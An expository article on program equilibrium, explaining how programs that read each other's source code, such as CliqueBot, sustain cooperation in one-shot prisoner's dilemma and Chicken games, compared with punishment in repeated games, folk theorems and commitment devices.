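# Punishment between programs that can read each other's source code

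## The prisoner's dilemma and games played by programs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In one branch of it, each player submits a computer program, which reads the source code of the other players' programs and then chooses the player's action. A program can be written to harm any opponent whose code fails some test. Such a program can sustain cooperation between players who meet only once and would otherwise do better to betray each other. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied this setting since the 1980s, mostly with very small games. The running examples here are two of these games, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

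### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950, as part of the RAND Corporation's research on game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. The payoffs matter more than the story. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

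| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are known as the temptation (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the penalty for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Grim (1997) describes these values as traditional. Other values work if they keep the same order and the reward exceeds the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. The second condition ensures that two players who take turns exploiting each other, which earns each an average of 2.5 per round with the values above, do worse than two who always cooperate.

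If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so game theorists say it *dominates* cooperation. The same is true for Column, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

The usual prediction for a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from a payoff of 1 to 0, whereas a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection rises from 3 to 5. A player who cooperates with some probability also always gains by lowering that probability to zero.

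### Chicken

In Chicken two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates the other. The best reply to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which earns 1 instead of 0. Chicken therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. Swerving and going straight then both earn 2 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change. Mutual swerving, like mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is not an equilibrium, because each player could do better by switching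 actions alone.

### How badly one player can hurt another

Any account of punishment needs a measure of how much harm is possible. The standard one is the *minimax value*, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies as well as possible to whatever they do. For player *i* in a two-player game it is

*v*ᵢ = min over the opponent's strategies of (max over *i*'s actions of *i*'s payoff),

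where the opponent may also choose at random between actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax value is 1. A player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and a player whose opponent defects can get at most 1. The minimax value in Chicken is also 1, because a player who swerves gets at least 1 and a player whose opponent goes straight can get at most 1.

Chicken is a useful second example because carrying out a threat in it can hurt the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harmful action is defection, which is the punisher's best action whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the harmful action is going straight. This gives the punisher 4 if the other driver swerves, but if both go straight, both get 0, and the punisher would have done better to swerve.

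### Programs that read each other

Either game can serve as the *base game* of a *program game*, in which each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the opponent's source code as its input, and the program's output is an action in the base game. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, then player 1's action is *p*(*q*), player 2's action is *q*(*p*), and the players receive the base game's payoffs for that pair of actions. The players make their only decisions when they write the programs, and the two actions take effect together, as in any one-shot game.

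A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others' programs stay fixed. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). His programs can also output probabilities, in which case the payoffs are averages.

The definition needs a rule for programs that never produce an answer. If each program first simulates the other to find out what it will do, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever stops. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, required every program to answer within a set time. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gave each player a default action that applies whenever the program fails to produce a legitimate one.

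The simplest entries in a program game are *constant programs*, which ignore the opponent's code and always play the same action. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If these were the only programs available, the program game would be equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium whatever other programs are available, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Open source code therefore adds other equilibrium outcomes without removing mutual defection.

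### CliqueBot

The best-known program that makes use of the opponent's code is two lines long:

```
if the opponent's source code is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Howard called it MIRROR, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls it Cooperate with Copies. Another common name, and the one used from here on, is CliqueBot. Two copies of it form an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as Tennenholtz shows with an argument that takes three lines:

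1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1.
3. Since 1 is less than 3, neither player gains by changing.

The argument covers every possible replacement because the remaining CliqueBot defects against all of them. Even a program that predicted CliqueBot's move and chose the best reply would get only 1.

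This is consistent with defection dominating cooperation under the same payoffs. The dominance argument compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. In the program game, Row chooses a program, and Column's action can depend on that program's text, so it may change when Row switches programs. Rubinstein makes the same point by separating rationality about actions from rationality about machines. The following table shows the effect for the three programs discussed so far, again with Row's payoff first.

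| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this table, CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot, and it does better when it meets its own copy. But against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, DefectBot would earn 5 and CliqueBot 1. How good a program is therefore depends on which other programs it meets.

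Howard illustrated the advantage with an imaginary tournament in which each of ten programs plays every other program once. Five always defect and five are MIRROR programs, and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each defector earns 1 in every game, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR earns 1 in each of its five games against defectors and 2 in each of its four games against other MIRRORs, for a total of 13.

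CliqueBot has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but it cannot simply store its full text, because the program would then be longer than the text it stored. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by building a reference to "my program" into the language. Howard solved it with a 37-line BASIC program. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. To accept only exact copies of itself, the program goes through its data twice. It first checks that the opponent's opening lines match the data, then that the remaining lines are the same data, labelled as data.

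Howard also considered the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, so no true dilemma exists between them. He answered that the programs could compare only the subroutine that each uses for the prisoner's dilemma and differ in everything else. He added that one could write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself, so that their cooperation would not depend on their being alike. A more practical weakness is that two CliqueBots defect against each other if one copy contains an extra space. FairBot and its relatives are meant to fix this by proving or simulating what the opponent will do instead of comparing texts.

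The same construction works in Chicken. The program swerves if the texts match and goes straight if they do not. Two copies both swerve and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program faces an opponent that goes straight, and so earns at most 1. Both drivers swerving is therefore an equilibrium outcome of the program game, though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff. If the other program also goes straight, the punisher gets 0, but it would have got 1 by swerving.

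### Who found it

Several people arrived at this program independently. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard, at the London School of Economics, published the idea in 1988 and learned of McAfee's result only as his own article was about to go to print. He was trying to make sense of an older argument, associated with Anatol Rapoport, that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision and should therefore both cooperate. Replacing the people with programs let him drop the assumption of rationality and ask only whether one program could recognise another. The economist Ken Binmore suggested that players might be able to read each other's type, and imagined them with code numbers written on their foreheads. Rubinstein treated the subject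 in a few pages of his 1998 book as a Turing machine game (a Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer). He compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if you do" yields no definite action when both players follow it. "I cooperate because otherwise you will defect" requires each player to know the other's intentions. "I cooperate if and only if you are like me" is a rule that a machine can carry out. Tennenholtz gave the setting its present name in 2004 and proved a general theorem about which payoffs programs can sustain in any game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, whereas Oesterheld names McAfee and Howard together as the first to show that such programs can cooperate.

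### Punishment without a later round

CliqueBot's second line serves the same purpose as retaliation in other settings. A program's *punishment clause* is the part that plays a harmful action when the opponent's code fails a test, called the *trigger*. CliqueBot's trigger is any difference between the two programs' source code. If the players changed the second line so that it cooperated too, CliqueBot would behave exactly like CooperateBot. The best reply to it would then be DefectBot, so cooperation would break down.

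When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and the second line, which defects, does not run. In game theory, the *equilibrium path* is what happens when every player does what the equilibrium prescribes. The defection is off this path because it happens only if somebody submits a different program.

Punishment is ordinarily understood to come after the act it punishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can use the current move to reward or punish earlier ones. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe that this works because the players will meet again, and that a game played once seems to leave no room for it. CliqueBot and its opponent act at the same time, so CliqueBot defects in response to the opponent's source code rather than to anything the opponent has done. The game ends once both programs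 have acted, which raises the question of what punishment means when there is no later round in which to carry it out.

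## How punishment works when a game is repeated

In a repeated game, a player who defects in one round can be punished in the next, because the other player has seen the defection and can respond. Suppose that two players play the prisoner's dilemma, see each other's moves, and then play again with probability *d*. Otherwise the game ends. The probability *d* is the same after every round and is called the *continuation probability*.

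A payoff two rounds ahead arrives only if the game continues twice, so it counts for *d*² of its face value. A player who gets *x* in every round therefore expects a total of

*x* + *dx* + *d*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a payoff of 3 per round adds up to 30 on average. The same formula describes a never-ending game between players who value a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. In that case, economists call *d* the *discount factor* and call players with a high *d* patient.

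### Grim trigger

The harshest simple strategy is *grim trigger*. It cooperates until either player defects, and from then on it defects for ever. Two players who both use it cooperate in every round. A player who thinks of defecting can compare the two totals, counted from the round of the defection:

- cooperating: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)
- defecting: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

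Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates earns 3 per round. A player who defects gets 5 once and then at most 1 per round, because the opponent always defects from then on. Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means *d* ≥ 1/2. When *d* is 0.9, cooperating earns a total of 30 and defecting earns at most 14. When *d* is 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting can earn 5.25, so grim trigger does not deter defection.

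The defector earns an extra 2 before the opponent can respond, and always keeps it. The punishment is earning 2 less in each later round. At *d* = 1/2 the expected number of later rounds is exactly one, so the expected loss equals the gain. Half the time, the game stops right after the defection and the defector is not punished.

### Would the punisher go through with it?

Two grim triggers are a Nash equilibrium when *d* is at least 1/2, but this doesn't show that a player would want to carry out the threat. A threat that works is never carried out, so a player could deter an opponent with a threat that would be foolish to carry out.

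*Subgame perfection*, a condition that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, rules this out. It requires each player's strategy to be a best reply after every history, including histories that should never occur. There are infinitely many histories and ways to depart from a strategy, but the *one-shot deviation test* makes the check manageable. It covers only deviations in which one player changes their action in the next round and then returns to the strategy. If no such deviation benefits the player after any history, the strategies are subgame perfect.

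The test is sufficient because distant rounds have almost no effect on a player's total payoff. If some endless departure from the strategy were profitable, a long but finite part of it would be profitable too. The last round of that finite departure is a one-shot change, which gains nothing if the strategy passes the test, so the player could drop it without loss. Repeating this step removes the whole departure without loss, so it could not have been profitable.

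For grim trigger, only two kinds of history matter. If nobody has defected, the calculation above applies. If somebody has, the opponent will defect in every remaining round whatever the player does, so cooperating once would earn 0 instead of 1 and improve nothing later. The punisher is therefore willing to defect, and grim trigger passes whenever *d* is at least 1/2.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that a player using grim trigger keeps defecting even after being the first to defect. A version that reacted only to the opponent's defections would not be subgame perfect. After a lone defection, the defector would have to cooperate in the next round against an opponent certain to defect, earning 0 instead of the 1 from defecting again.

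### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the previous one. It became famous for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and Axelrod praised it for being "provocable", among other things. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round. The player then earns 5 and 0 over the two rounds instead of 3 and 3. This gains 2 at once and loses 3 one round later, so cooperating throughout is at least as good when 3*d* ≥ 2, or *d* ≥ 2/3. Defecting forever stops being profitable at *d* = 1/2, as with grim trigger. Two players using tit-for-tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when *d* is at least 2/3.

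But they fail the one-shot deviation test. Tit-for-tat's move depends only on the last round, so four cases cover every history after the first move. The table gives one player's payoffs in the following rounds, first if the player follows tit-for-tat and then if the player departs from it once.

| In the last round | Tit-for-tat prescribes | Following it | Departing once | Following is best when |
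|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | *d* ≥ 2/3 |
| only the opponent defected | defect | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | *d* ≤ 2/3 |
| both defected | defect | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 0, 5, 0, 5 … | *d* ≤ 1/4 |
| only this player defected | cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5 … | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | *d* ≥ 1/4 |

A tit-for-tat player whose opponent has just defected alone can retaliate or overlook the defection. Retaliating starts an alternation in which the two take turns exploiting each other, worth 5 / (1 − *d*²) to the player who retaliates. Overlooking the defection is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), because the opponent is about to copy the player's last move, which was to cooperate, and cooperation resumes at once. Retaliating is at least as good only if 5 ≥ 3(1 + *d*), or *d* ≤ 2/3. After mutual defection, continuing to defect is worth 1 / (1 − *d*), while cooperating once is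 worth 5*d* / (1 − *d*²), so continuing to defect is best only if *d* ≤ 1/4. The threat of retaliation deters defection only if *d* ≥ 2/3, and above 2/3 a player does better by not carrying it out. No value of *d* meets all these conditions, so tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect with these payoffs.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which payoffs would make tit-for-tat subgame perfect. If the sucker's payoff were −1 instead of 0, it would be subgame perfect at *d* = 1/2 and at no other value. At that value, every sequence of actions is an equally good reply to tit-for-tat, so the punisher is indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium accidental. They also prove a more general result about *reactive* strategies, which depend on the opponent's past actions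 but not the player's own. If one player's strategy is reactive and the pair stays subgame perfect over a range of values of *d*, both players must always defect.

As the table shows, an opponent playing tit-for-tat will cooperate with a player who cooperated in the last round, even if the opponent has just defected. The player's prospects are therefore the same whether or not the opponent defected, but tit-for-tat prescribes retaliation if it did and cooperation if it didn't. Retaliating and cooperating can both be best replies only if they are worth exactly the same to the player.

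A strategy that also depends on the player's own past moves avoids this and is less harsh than grim trigger. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for two rounds and then cooperate again, and that any departure during those rounds restarts the two rounds. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the punishment deters defection when *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, or when *d* is at least about 0.62. A player who cooperates too early loses 1 and prolongs the punishment, so neither player wants to end it early. One round of mutual defection would never be enough, because the defector would gain 2 for certain and lose 2 only with probability *d*, which is below 1.

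### What retaliation needs

Retaliation deters defection only if the other player sees the defection, there is a later round in which to respond, the players care enough about that round, and the punisher is willing to retaliate when it comes.

Punishment cannot sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. If they know that they will play exactly 20 rounds, both defect in the 20th, because nothing follows it. Cooperation in the 19th then earns no reward, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen adds that uncertainty about the end does not help if the players know a date by which the game must be over. A constant chance of continuing sustains cooperation, because it makes the future look the same from every round. It also does not help if both players commit simultaneously, before the first round, to a strategy for all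 20 rounds. A strategy that ends with cooperation earns less than the same strategy with defection in the last round, and defection throughout remains the only equilibrium outcome.

Uncertainty about what kind of player the opponent is can restore cooperation in a long game of fixed length. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy". In the prisoner's dilemma, a crazy player would be one who plays grim trigger whatever the incentives. An ordinary player who defects early gives up the chance of many rounds of cooperation with such an opponent. If enough rounds remain, this possible loss outweighs the immediate gain from defecting, so even two ordinary players cooperate until near the end.

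Retaliation also depends on players being able to detect cheating. If firms observe only a market price, for example, they can mistake a fall in demand for cheating and start a price war when no firm has cheated. Private information hinders cooperation even more. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that must remain credible for all sufficiently high values of *d* at once. A wide range of outcomes meets this requirement if players observe each other's actions. But if each player receives only private signals, independent of the other's given the actions taken, the players of a prisoner's dilemma defect in every round.

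The patience players need depends on the punishment. In the examples above, the threshold for *d* was 1/2 for permanent defection, about 0.62 for two rounds of defection and 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

Making players willing to punish is harder in Chicken, where going straight can hurt the driver who does it. Suppose that both drivers swerve until one goes straight, and that both go straight in every round after that. The first driver to go straight gets 4 once and then at most 1 per round, instead of 3 per round, so the threat deters when *d* is at least 1/3. The drivers' strategies are then a Nash equilibrium, but no value of *d* makes them subgame perfect, because once the punishment has begun, each driver gets 0 in every round and would get 1 by swerving.

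A shorter punishment solves the problem. After any departure, both drivers go straight for one round and then return to swerving. If either driver swerves during the punishment round, they repeat the punishment in the next round. That driver gains 1 by avoiding the crash but loses 3 in the next round, when the drivers crash instead of both swerving. If *d* is at least 1/3, neither driver gains by avoiding the crash. Going straight when both should swerve also gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the same threshold deters it.

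### The folk theorems

The *folk theorem* got its name because economists had long known the result without being sure whom to credit. In its Nash version, if a pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above that player's minimax value, and the players are patient enough (*d* is close enough to 1), then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. The proof uses a general form of grim trigger. The players follow the pattern until one of them departs from it, and the others then hold that player to the minimax value for ever. For patient players, the one-time gain from departing is small compared with the losses in all later rounds.

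The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma Row always cooperates and Column defects in three rounds out of every five. Row then averages 1.2 and Column 4.2. Both averages are above the minimax value of 1, so sufficiently patient players can sustain even this arrangement. Row accepts it because refusing would bring only 1 per round.

The subgame-perfect version of the folk theorem also requires that the punishers want to punish. James Friedman had shown in the 1970s that this is easy when the threat is a return to an equilibrium of the base game, as in grim trigger, since nobody gains by deviating from an equilibrium alone. Such threats sustain only outcomes that every player prefers to that equilibrium. To make harsher threats credible, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, used strategies that punish anyone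 who fails to punish an offender, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Their proofs assume that players do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this assumption matters. A punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the offender gets 0, so each punishment has to be enforced by the threat of a longer one. If players discount later rounds, the punishment needed eventually becomes more severe than one of any length can be.

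Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy for two players is the one already applied to Chicken. After any departure, both players use the actions that hold each other to their minimax values for a fixed number of rounds, and any further departure restarts the count. Both players suffer during the punishment and can return to the original pattern only by completing it. The second theorem therefore allows two sufficiently patient players to reach every outcome that the Nash version does, but with threats that are in the punisher's interest to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 sequel, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, gives conditions under which the sets of Nash and perfect equilibrium payoffs coincide at some *d* below 1, not only in the limit.

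Punishment can be harder to sustain with more than two players. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 in a single round, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, because punishers hurt themselves as much as the offender and can't be rewarded separately. When payoffs can vary independently, the group can give punishers slightly more in later rounds, and the folk theorem holds again.

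Subgame perfection requires only that no player can gain at any point by departing from the strategies alone. Two players who could talk might still agree to cancel a punishment that hurts them both, a problem known as renegotiation. Rasmusen has a more basic complaint about the theorem. So many patterns of behaviour, including permanent defection, are subgame perfect in an infinitely repeated game that we learn almost nothing about what players will do by showing that one of them is an equilibrium.

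## How source code takes the place of later rounds

Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for games played only once. He extended CliqueBot to any number of players and any finite set of actions, and showed that the resulting programs can sustain any payoffs that players acting independently could produce in the base game, as long as each player gets at least their minimax value.

### Tennenholtz's theorem

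The players first agree on an action for each of them. This action can be a mixture, such as cooperating with probability 0.4. In that case the program outputs the probabilities and the computer draws each player's action separately.

All *n* players submit the same text. It stores every player's agreed action. For every pair of players *i* and *j*, it also stores the action that *j* plays to help hold *i* to the minimax value. With three players, this makes three agreed actions and six punishing ones. The rest of the program compares texts:

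```
for k = 1, 2, ..., n:
    if k is not my number and player k's text differs from mine:
        play my minimax action against player k, and stop
play my agreed action
```

Each program can look up the number of the player who submitted it, so identical texts can produce different actions. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so he writes out the comparison for each player separately. The proof that nobody gains by submitting another program has four steps:

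1. If everybody submits this program, all the comparisons succeed and each player gets the agreed payoff.
2. If only player *i* submits something else, every other program finds matching texts until it reaches player *i*. It then plays its minimax action against *i*.
3. Together these actions hold player *i* to the minimax value at most, whatever *i*'s new program does. That program can read the probabilities with which the others will punish, but not the results of the draws.
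4. The agreed payoff is at least the minimax value, so player *i* has gained nothing.

Tennenholtz also states the converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax value. This holds because programs in his language can test whether two texts are identical but cannot analyse what a text does. The other programs therefore respond in the same way to every text that matches nobody else's. A player getting less than the minimax value could submit a unique text that plays the best action against that response. The best action against any fixed behaviour of the others earns at least the minimax value, so the player would gain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) accordingly states the theorem as an "if and only if".

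The theorem also covers unequal arrangements, such as one where Row always cooperates and Column defects three times out of five. Two programs can sustain this in a single round if their text specifies that Row cooperates, Column defects with probability 0.6, and either player punishes by defecting. Row's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and Column's is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, the same as their averages in the repeated game.

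For Chicken, the text that stores "swerve" as both agreed actions and "go straight" as both punishing ones is the Chicken version of CliqueBot. The programs can also sustain any agreement in which Row always swerves and Column swerves with probability *q*. Row then gets 1 + 2*q*, which is never less than 1, and Column gets 4 − *q*. At *q* = 1/2, for example, Row gets 2 and Column gets 3.5. At *q* = 0, Column always goes straight, which is one of Chicken's ordinary equilibria, so the drivers don't need to read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves more generally that, if the rules allow constant programs, every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes is also a program equilibrium, because a player who faces a constant program can change only their own action.

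### When two players deviate at once

The theorem rules out gains only for a player who deviates alone. Suppose that players 2 and 4 out of five both change their programs. Because the other three programs compare texts in the same fixed order, they all find player 2's change first and punish player 2, and none of them targets player 4. Even player 2's punishment can fail, because player 4's original program would have taken part in it and the new one may not.

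In one small game, a runner leaves a building by the left or the right door, and two guards each choose a door to stand at. The runner gets 0 if both guards are at the runner's door and 1 otherwise. If each guard tosses a coin, both stand at the runner's door a quarter of the time, so the runner averages 3/4. Guards who choose independently cannot push this average any lower, so 3/4 is the runner's minimax value. But if the runner and one guard replace their programs together, that guard can always stand at the door the runner doesn't use, and the runner always gets 1.

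With only two players, a joint deviation removes both punishing programs. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use a stricter standard for a related kind of game, requiring that no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. They point out that ordinary games almost never have such an equilibrium, and give a condition under which one exists when players can condition their actions on one another's.

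### What happens to the patience condition

The difference between programs and repeated play comes down to one inequality. Let *A* be a player's agreed payoff, *D* the most that the player can get by deviating while the others keep to the agreement, and *v* the minimax value. If the others punish a deviation for ever, the deviator gets *D* once and at most *v* in each later round. Multiplying the totals by 1 − *d* shows that the agreement holds when

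*A* ≥ (1 − *d*)*D* + *d* *v*.

With *A* = 3 and *v* = 1, this gives the earlier threshold of *d* = 1/2 for the dilemma, where *D* is 5, and 1/3 for Chicken, where *D* is 4. In the program game the condition is simply

*A* ≥ *v*.

The temptation *D* has dropped out because the deviator never receives it. A player who replaces CliqueBot with DefectBot would get 5 only if the opponent's program still cooperated, but that program reads the new source code before it acts, so it defects in the same round. The deviator therefore loses 2 immediately, whereas a player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 before the punishment begins.

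The size of the temptation therefore does not affect whether CliqueBot deters defection. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 100 instead of 5, and the payoff for being exploited were −100. Grim trigger would deter defection only if *d* were at least 97/99, or about 0.98. CliqueBot would deter it without any change, because a deviator would still get at most 1.

Setting *d* to 1 in the first inequality also removes *D*. In this respect, a program game played once resembles a repeated game between infinitely patient players. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives a folk theorem for players who care only about their long-run average, which a gain in a single round doesn't change. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, it includes payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value. Players who discount the future may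 not be able to sustain such payoffs, because a player whose average payoff is already the minimax value loses nothing by taking a gain today.

Programs that read each other's source code can also punish a defection planned for a known last round. In a repeated dilemma of known length, a player whose opponent reacts only to moves can safely defect in the last round, because the opponent has no later round in which to respond. An opponent that reads the player's source code can detect the planned defection before the first round begins.

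Players who rely on source code need to see the text that will actually run, whereas in repeated play they only need to see what the others have done. Comparing two texts gives a definite result, but players who see only the effects of each other's actions can mistake bad luck for cheating. A program also carries out whatever its author wrote, so the players don't have to decide whether to punish after a deviation. Whether an opponent should believe that the author would write a punishment into the program is a separate question.

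### Denial and punishment

The response to a deviation comes so early that "punishment" may not be the right word for it. Military strategists use a helpful distinction, drawn by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, between *deterrence by punishment* and *deterrence by denial*. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes deterrence by punishment as threatening an aggressor with unacceptable harm after the fact. Deterrence by denial means convincing the aggressor that the attack will not succeed without unacceptable losses.

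Grim trigger is clearly punishment in this sense, since the defector gets the 5 but receives lower payoffs in later rounds. CliqueBot prevents the defector from getting the 5, which is denial. But it also leaves the defector with 1 instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating, so the defector is worse off than if the attempt had merely failed.

Part of CliqueBot's response only denies DefectBot the gain from defecting, and the rest is a penalty. A milder CliqueBot that defected only half the time when the texts differ would give DefectBot 5 or 1 with equal probability. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, which is enough to remove the gain, and two copies of this milder program are still an equilibrium. The ordinary CliqueBot defects every time, which lowers DefectBot's payoff by another 2 as a penalty.

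In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher loses nothing by imposing the penalty, because defection dominates and the punisher would choose it even without any wish to deter. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasts self-interested force with hurting, which "gains nothing and saves nothing directly" and can only make people behave so as to avoid it. Defection in the dilemma both gains and saves something, so it is a poor fit for his description of hurting.

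The crash in Chicken, which hurts the punisher too, fits it much better. To remove the gain of a deviator who goes straight, the punisher would need to go straight only a quarter of the time, since the deviator would then average 3/4 × 4 = 3. Going straight every time makes the penalty harsher but raises the punisher's own expected loss from 1/4 to 1. By the time a crash happens, the deviator has already submitted a program, so only the prospect of a crash can influence which program it chooses.

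Snyder also compared the two kinds of response by how likely they are and how much damage they do, as Yamashita summarises in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Nuclear punishment would do great damage, but the attacker may doubt that it will be carried out and finds the damage hard to estimate. Denial does less damage, but it is more likely to happen and easier to calculate. When everybody can read a program's code, its response is certain and the attacker can calculate it exactly. In both respects CliqueBot looks more like denial, even in Chicken, where its response does the most harm. Snyder himself thought that no "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two was possible. In program games, "punishment" is still a useful word for any response that leaves the deviator worse off than the agreement would, even if the response does not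 come later.

### Commitment devices

CliqueBot makes its action depend on the opponent's text rather than the opponent's action. Conditions on actions can go wrong when they refer to each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If both players of the prisoner's dilemma commit to matching each other, as in Rubinstein's "I cooperate if and only if you do", they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

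In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard of the MIRROR program) tried to avoid circularity with an infinite hierarchy, in which rules at each level respond only to rules at the level below. Kalai and colleagues found a simpler way. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, such as a program, a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement, and a fixed function assigns a pair of base-game actions to every pair of devices. A device can respond to the other device, but not to the other device's resulting action.

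Each retailer's advertisement would contain a posted price and a rule that applies to the competitor's *posted* price. If two shops each post $500 and promise to undercut the other by $50, both sell at $450 and the calculation ends there. CliqueBot avoids circularity in the same way, by responding to its opponent's source code and not to the resulting action. Programs that simulate their opponents respond to that action, so they need another safeguard against running forever.

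Bastianello and Ismail keep conditions on actions and add a rule that gives all players the worst payoff in the game if their conditions fit no outcome, or fit several with none that is best for everyone. With two players, this sustains every pair of actions that gives each at least their guaranteed payoff. With four or more players, it sustains every combination of actions, however bad for some of them, because the players can arrange their conditions so that any single deviation triggers this rule. Much of the punishment then comes from the rule rather than from the players.

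### What "voluntary" means

Kalai and colleagues also want their devices to be *voluntary*, meaning that each player can play the base game as if there were no devices. This requires a neutral device for every action, which plays that action whatever the opponent chooses. The opponent's devices must also be unable to tell one neutral device from another, so that a player who declines to commit keeps their action private.

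They illustrate this with a divorce settlement that has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, or appear without a lawyer and either cooperate or be aggressive. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who comes alone. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, so it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire one, and each gets a payoff of 3.

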